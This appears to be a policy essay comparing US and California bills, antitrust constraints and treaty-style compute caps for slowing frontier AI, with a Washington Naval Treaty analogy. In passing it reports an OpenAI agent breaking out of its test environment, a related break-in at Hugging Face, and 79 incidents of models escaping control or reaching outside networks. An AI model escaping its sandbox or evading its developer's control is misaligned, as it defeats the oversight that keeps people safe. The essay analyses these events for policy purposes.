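Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, in the week that OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment. It has three tiers:

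- A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, pass a yearly independent audit and join a public federal register.
- A very large developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed verification organization to assess it continuously. About five companies would qualify.

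FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft, from June, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A developer with billions from investors but no product would have been exempt. Under the July bill, that developer would enter the lowest tier as soon as it crossed the compute threshold, and the spending test would move it to a higher tier once it had modest sales.

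Suspension orders could apply to all three tiers. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Like the state laws, the bill sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90. The developer would get a fast hearing, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no hearing before the company lost two models.

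Section 8 would also have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, so the bill would have limited the government's existing powers while creating a new one.

A developer that ignored an order could owe fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. In the earlier example of five developers in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that continued for six months while its rivals waited gained €5 billion, or about €27 million a day. A fine of $10 million a day would not cancel that gain, so deterrence would depend largely on how seriously executives took the threat of prosecution.

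The bill's duty to report dangers covered fewer developers than its power to suspend models. Only verification organizations would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and only top-tier developers would have to hire one. The government could suspend a small laboratory's model, but nobody would have to tell the secretary that the model was dangerous. The bill also gave the new regulator no budget and no power to demand documents.

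The sponsors did not present the bill as a way to slow the industry. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". This description is fair because a suspension order requires a finding about a particular model, so the secretary could not issue one merely because all the leading developers were moving too fast.

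*What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws. Several supporters were uneasy about preemption, the replacement of state rules by federal ones. The July bill would have displaced state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted the state requirements to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

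Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on independent verification organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

### Approval before release

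Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until a regulator approves it, whereas under FRONTIER a developer may release a model unless the secretary intervenes. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), and his bill relies on outside organizations to evaluate models.

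Requiring approval makes it easier for officials to be cautious. If the evidence about a model is unclear, FRONTIER lets the release go ahead, while MONITOR holds it back. But a slow or understaffed regulator delays harmless models too. Licensing also does little about models that a company never releases. A developer could use an unapproved model in its own research to build a better one, while the public would see only the slower stream of releases.

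The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also block releases, but only by developers that don't take part in an Energy Department testing program. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the program and hand over requested materials, including a model's weights. A company that released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so a company could still release a model that did badly. The tests would mainly give Congress evidence for a later law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

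### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a general limit on the speed of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three main frontier bills with sponsors from both parties.

Much of the draft resembles the other bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. Jacobs describes the bill as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release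 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Its distinguishing clause would let CAISI require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as compute. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could use either power even if no catastrophe were imminent.

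Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting them slows progress less than the cut in compute growth suggests. If CAISI let training compute double each year instead of growing fivefold, and training methods kept improving threefold a year, the combined gain would fall from 15-fold to sixfold a year. A hundredfold improvement would then take about 2.6 years instead of 1.7.

A limit on capabilities would also cover better methods, but CAISI would need a measure of general capability that companies could not game. If a model exceeded the limit, the realistic remedy would be to restrict its use, since the only way to undo the training is to delete the weights.

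Applying the same growth limit to every company would preserve the leader's advantage. If one developer has ten times the compute of another and both double theirs each year, the most the limit allows, the ratio stays at ten. That makes the limit more acceptable to leaders and less acceptable to other developers. It would also largely avoid disputes over which company should make concessions, because each would slow down by the same factor and know that the law required its rivals to do the same.

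The main weakness is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest training run would be about 11 times as large by then.

### California's cap on self-improvement

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to the San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between safety and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of compute that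 companies devote to self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could also require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risk. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

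Reports differ on how strict the package is. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as including emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A cap amounts to a moratorium only if the office sets it at or near zero.

Under a 20 percent cap, a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement, while one with 200,000 chips could use 40,000. Either company could raise its limit by buying more chips. If a company's compute grew as fast as Kumar and Manning expect for the whole industry, about 4.1-fold a year, a fixed cap would let its self-improvement research grow just as quickly. To stop that growth, the office would have to cut the cap by about 30 percent every quarter, from 20 percent to about 5 percent after a year. The office could do this through its quarterly reviews,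 but each cut would need findings that could hold up in court.

The waiting period may matter more. If a company used each model to help build the next, and each took four months to build, it could produce three generations a year. A one-month wait before using each new model internally would reduce that to 2.4. Neither the EU's law nor the three state laws require such a wait.

The effect of these proposals will depend largely on how they define self-improvement. An AI system that designs and runs training experiments by itself clearly qualifies. A human researcher who uses an AI assistant to write code is a harder case, and METR's findings on Anthropic suggest that such help already accounts for much of the recent speedup. A definition broad enough to include this help could also cover nearly all of a modern laboratory's research.

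Becker has not named the five labs. A rule for the five fastest also needs a way to measure speed, and a company near the cutoff would have a reason to appear slower than it is. Jurisdiction is also a problem because much of the computing takes place in other states, such as at a huge data center in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. A developer with offices in California could hardly ignore the law, but it could argue in court that the state may not control research done elsewhere.

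Bonta told reporters he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act. His office sued OpenAI in November for failing to secure and monitor the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the company had later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. The legislature begins its regular work on January 4, 2027.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

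Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain precursor traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. Because the ban would apply to every developer, no one would have to choose which ones to slow down. Defining what is banned would be difficult, however, because no agreed test for superintelligence exists.

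The precursor traits are meant to stop development before it becomes dangerous, but they widen the ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the same kind of research as Becker's bill, but would prohibit it instead of setting an adjustable cap.

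### What developers have asked for

Developers have joined this debate. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay on the subject that September.

Anthropic's proposed bill focuses on testing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the confidential draft, which the company circulated to lawmakers and based on a framework it had promoted since June. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test each laboratory and its models. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

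Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. FRONTIER is stronger on at least one point, since its July version allows suspension of a model's development as well as its release or use. The criticism about existing powers is less specific to Anthropic's bill, because FRONTIER's July version also required an imminent catastrophe and closed off other federal routes on that ground. Whatever its effect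 on safety, a strict legal standard has an obvious attraction for Anthropic, which lost two models to an unexplained letter in June.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes it hard for the leading developers to agree on a slower pace, even if they want one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products is close to a central example of what it prohibits. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

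Good motives are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to pause would make much the same argument, though perhaps with better evidence.

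Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work does not need to wait for one. They may have had different activities in mind. Companies can share test methods or warn each other of a jailbreak with little legal risk, but agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs is riskier because it could limit what they sell.

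On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The claim will be hard to sustain. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete, and the Supreme Court held that similar behavior was not enough without facts suggesting an actual agreement. Similar speeches are even weaker evidence than similar behavior, particularly as the AI companies kept releasing models. But the suit may make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

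In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss safety in private can also discuss prices. But guidance offers only limited protection, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but cannot stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing.

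Developers could get stronger protection from antitrust claims in two ways. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its reporting rules, gives companies a defense when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervised. Manufacturers of medical supplies worked under such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Alternatively, a legislature can impose the limit itself. Companies that obey a statute have not conspired, and they are free to lobby for it together. Developers who want a slower pace therefore have a reason to support a bill such as SAFE or California's. This option also undercuts those who cite antitrust law as a reason for doing nothing.

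### Equal compute caps

A national law does not cover foreign rivals, so some proposals rely on a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* examines compute caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that falls at the strict end of the proposals. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³, and would put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under international monitoring. Sixteen chips at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and six months to reach 10²³, so smaller clusters could stay outside the system with little danger. At the permissive end, *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a limit on how fast a system may run.

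The same cap affects developers very differently. The table shows how long three clusters would take to reach each limit at 40 percent utilization.

| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 H100 equivalents, as at New Carlisle | 1 hour | 41 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s, like Tamarack's | 3 days | 8 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would stop the owner of the largest cluster within weeks. If Tamarack's runs grew fivefold a year from its current 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach the cap in a little over two years, and by then it would have caught up with a leader that had stopped there. An equal cap therefore stops whoever is ahead first, without naming any developer, as in the pacing pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

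Under a compute cap, the leader gives up the most and has the strongest reason to refuse. A low cap also requires intrusive enforcement. Inspectors could count the sites capable of 10²⁷ FLOP from satellite images, but to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP they would have to look for clusters that fit in a single room.

Better training methods would make any fixed cap less restrictive over time, just as they weaken fixed thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Compliance with that restriction would be far harder to check than compliance with a cap, since a new method can be a few lines of code.

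### Unequal limits and the Washington Naval Treaty

An agreement could instead give each party a different limit, as governments tried to do with battleships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building fleets that none of them could easily afford, each because the others were. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building, scrap many of their ships and fix the size of their fleets in proportion to what they already had.

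Five powers signed the treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Capital ship limit (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No single capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the powers agreed to a ten-year break in building new ones.

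Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure but accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. That made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. American codebreakers had also read Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if pressed.

The limits on battleships held for more than a decade. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, only a maximum of 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns for each ship, and the navies promptly began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Italy and Japan built some that were heavier than they declared, and the treaty provided no inspectors. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of the gap and gave Japan about 70 percent of the American tonnage in some classes and equality in submarines. France and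 Italy refused to accept its main limits.

By then many Japanese naval officers and nationalists resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the London treaty through. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equal limits, walked out of another conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused, and was free of all limits by the end of that year. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaties had allowed.

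Basing limits on existing strength, as Hughes did for navies, would produce a much harsher ratio in AI. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the largest American training run used about 13 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. Japan resented being limited to 60 percent of American tonnage, and a freeze at existing levels would limit China to less than 8 percent of American compute. A negotiated ratio would have to be far more generous, so the United States would have to let China partly catch up. The naval powers eased a similar problem by agreeing to limit fortifications in exchange for acceptance of the ratio. An AI agreement might offer access to chips instead, though a country that gained chips could later use them to break its limit.

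If a treaty limited only pre-training, developers would put more compute into reinforcement learning and inference, much as navies built more cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. Cheating is also easier with compute than with ships. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, but a large cluster can finish a prohibited training run in weeks, and the data center looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

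Still, the treaty shows that rivals can agree on unequal limits without a world authority. Such limits can last for years while each side prefers them to a race, but the treaty failed when one party no longer did.

### Objections and replies

The objection American lawmakers raise most readily is that a law slowing five Californian companies does nothing to slow a Chinese one. One reply is that domestic limits can depend on what foreign competitors do. After Japan left the naval treaty system, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty with an "escalator" clause, which let them exceed its limits if another country did. They used it in 1938 to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Becker's quarterly review could work similarly, with the state loosening the cap if a foreign laboratory caught up. Some companies' safety frameworks already contain similar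 clauses, but the company itself judges whether a rival's progress justifies the exception. A public authority has less to gain from deciding that it does. The weakness of such clauses is that a false alarm about a rival can also end the restraint.

Every power over release is less useful for open-weight models. A suspension order under FRONTIER can keep a developer from publishing new weights, but it has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, works better for these models because it comes before any copies exist, but it would not bind a foreign developer that posts its weights online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limits large-scale post-training, presumably because this could slow what others build from an open-weight model, but the limit would not cover fine-tuning that takes only a few chips.

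Limits might also entrench the leading companies, which strengthens the charge of regulatory capture. Caps on growth or on a share of compute preserve existing ratios, so a company with the most chips keeps its advantage by law. Equal absolute caps would instead reduce that advantage. Becker's bill partly avoids the problem by leaving out smaller laboratories, which could then catch up. The state would eventually have to add them to the list, probably just as they began to compete.

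Verification is the hardest of these problems, and most of the proposed solutions are not yet in place. California's monthly reports would depend on evaluators who can distinguish self-improvement from other research, which existing classifiers of AI training cannot do. Becker said that the cost of the evaluations was still undetermined. SAFE's evaluators would have a much better chance of making this distinction because they would work inside the companies, where they could read research plans and talk to employees. However, the government does not yet have many people with the necessary skills. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could check compute accounts as well as safety tests if a law required it. A treaty would also require each government to admit the other side's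 inspectors to its most valuable data centers. The naval powers never accepted comparable inspections, even of ships visible from shore.
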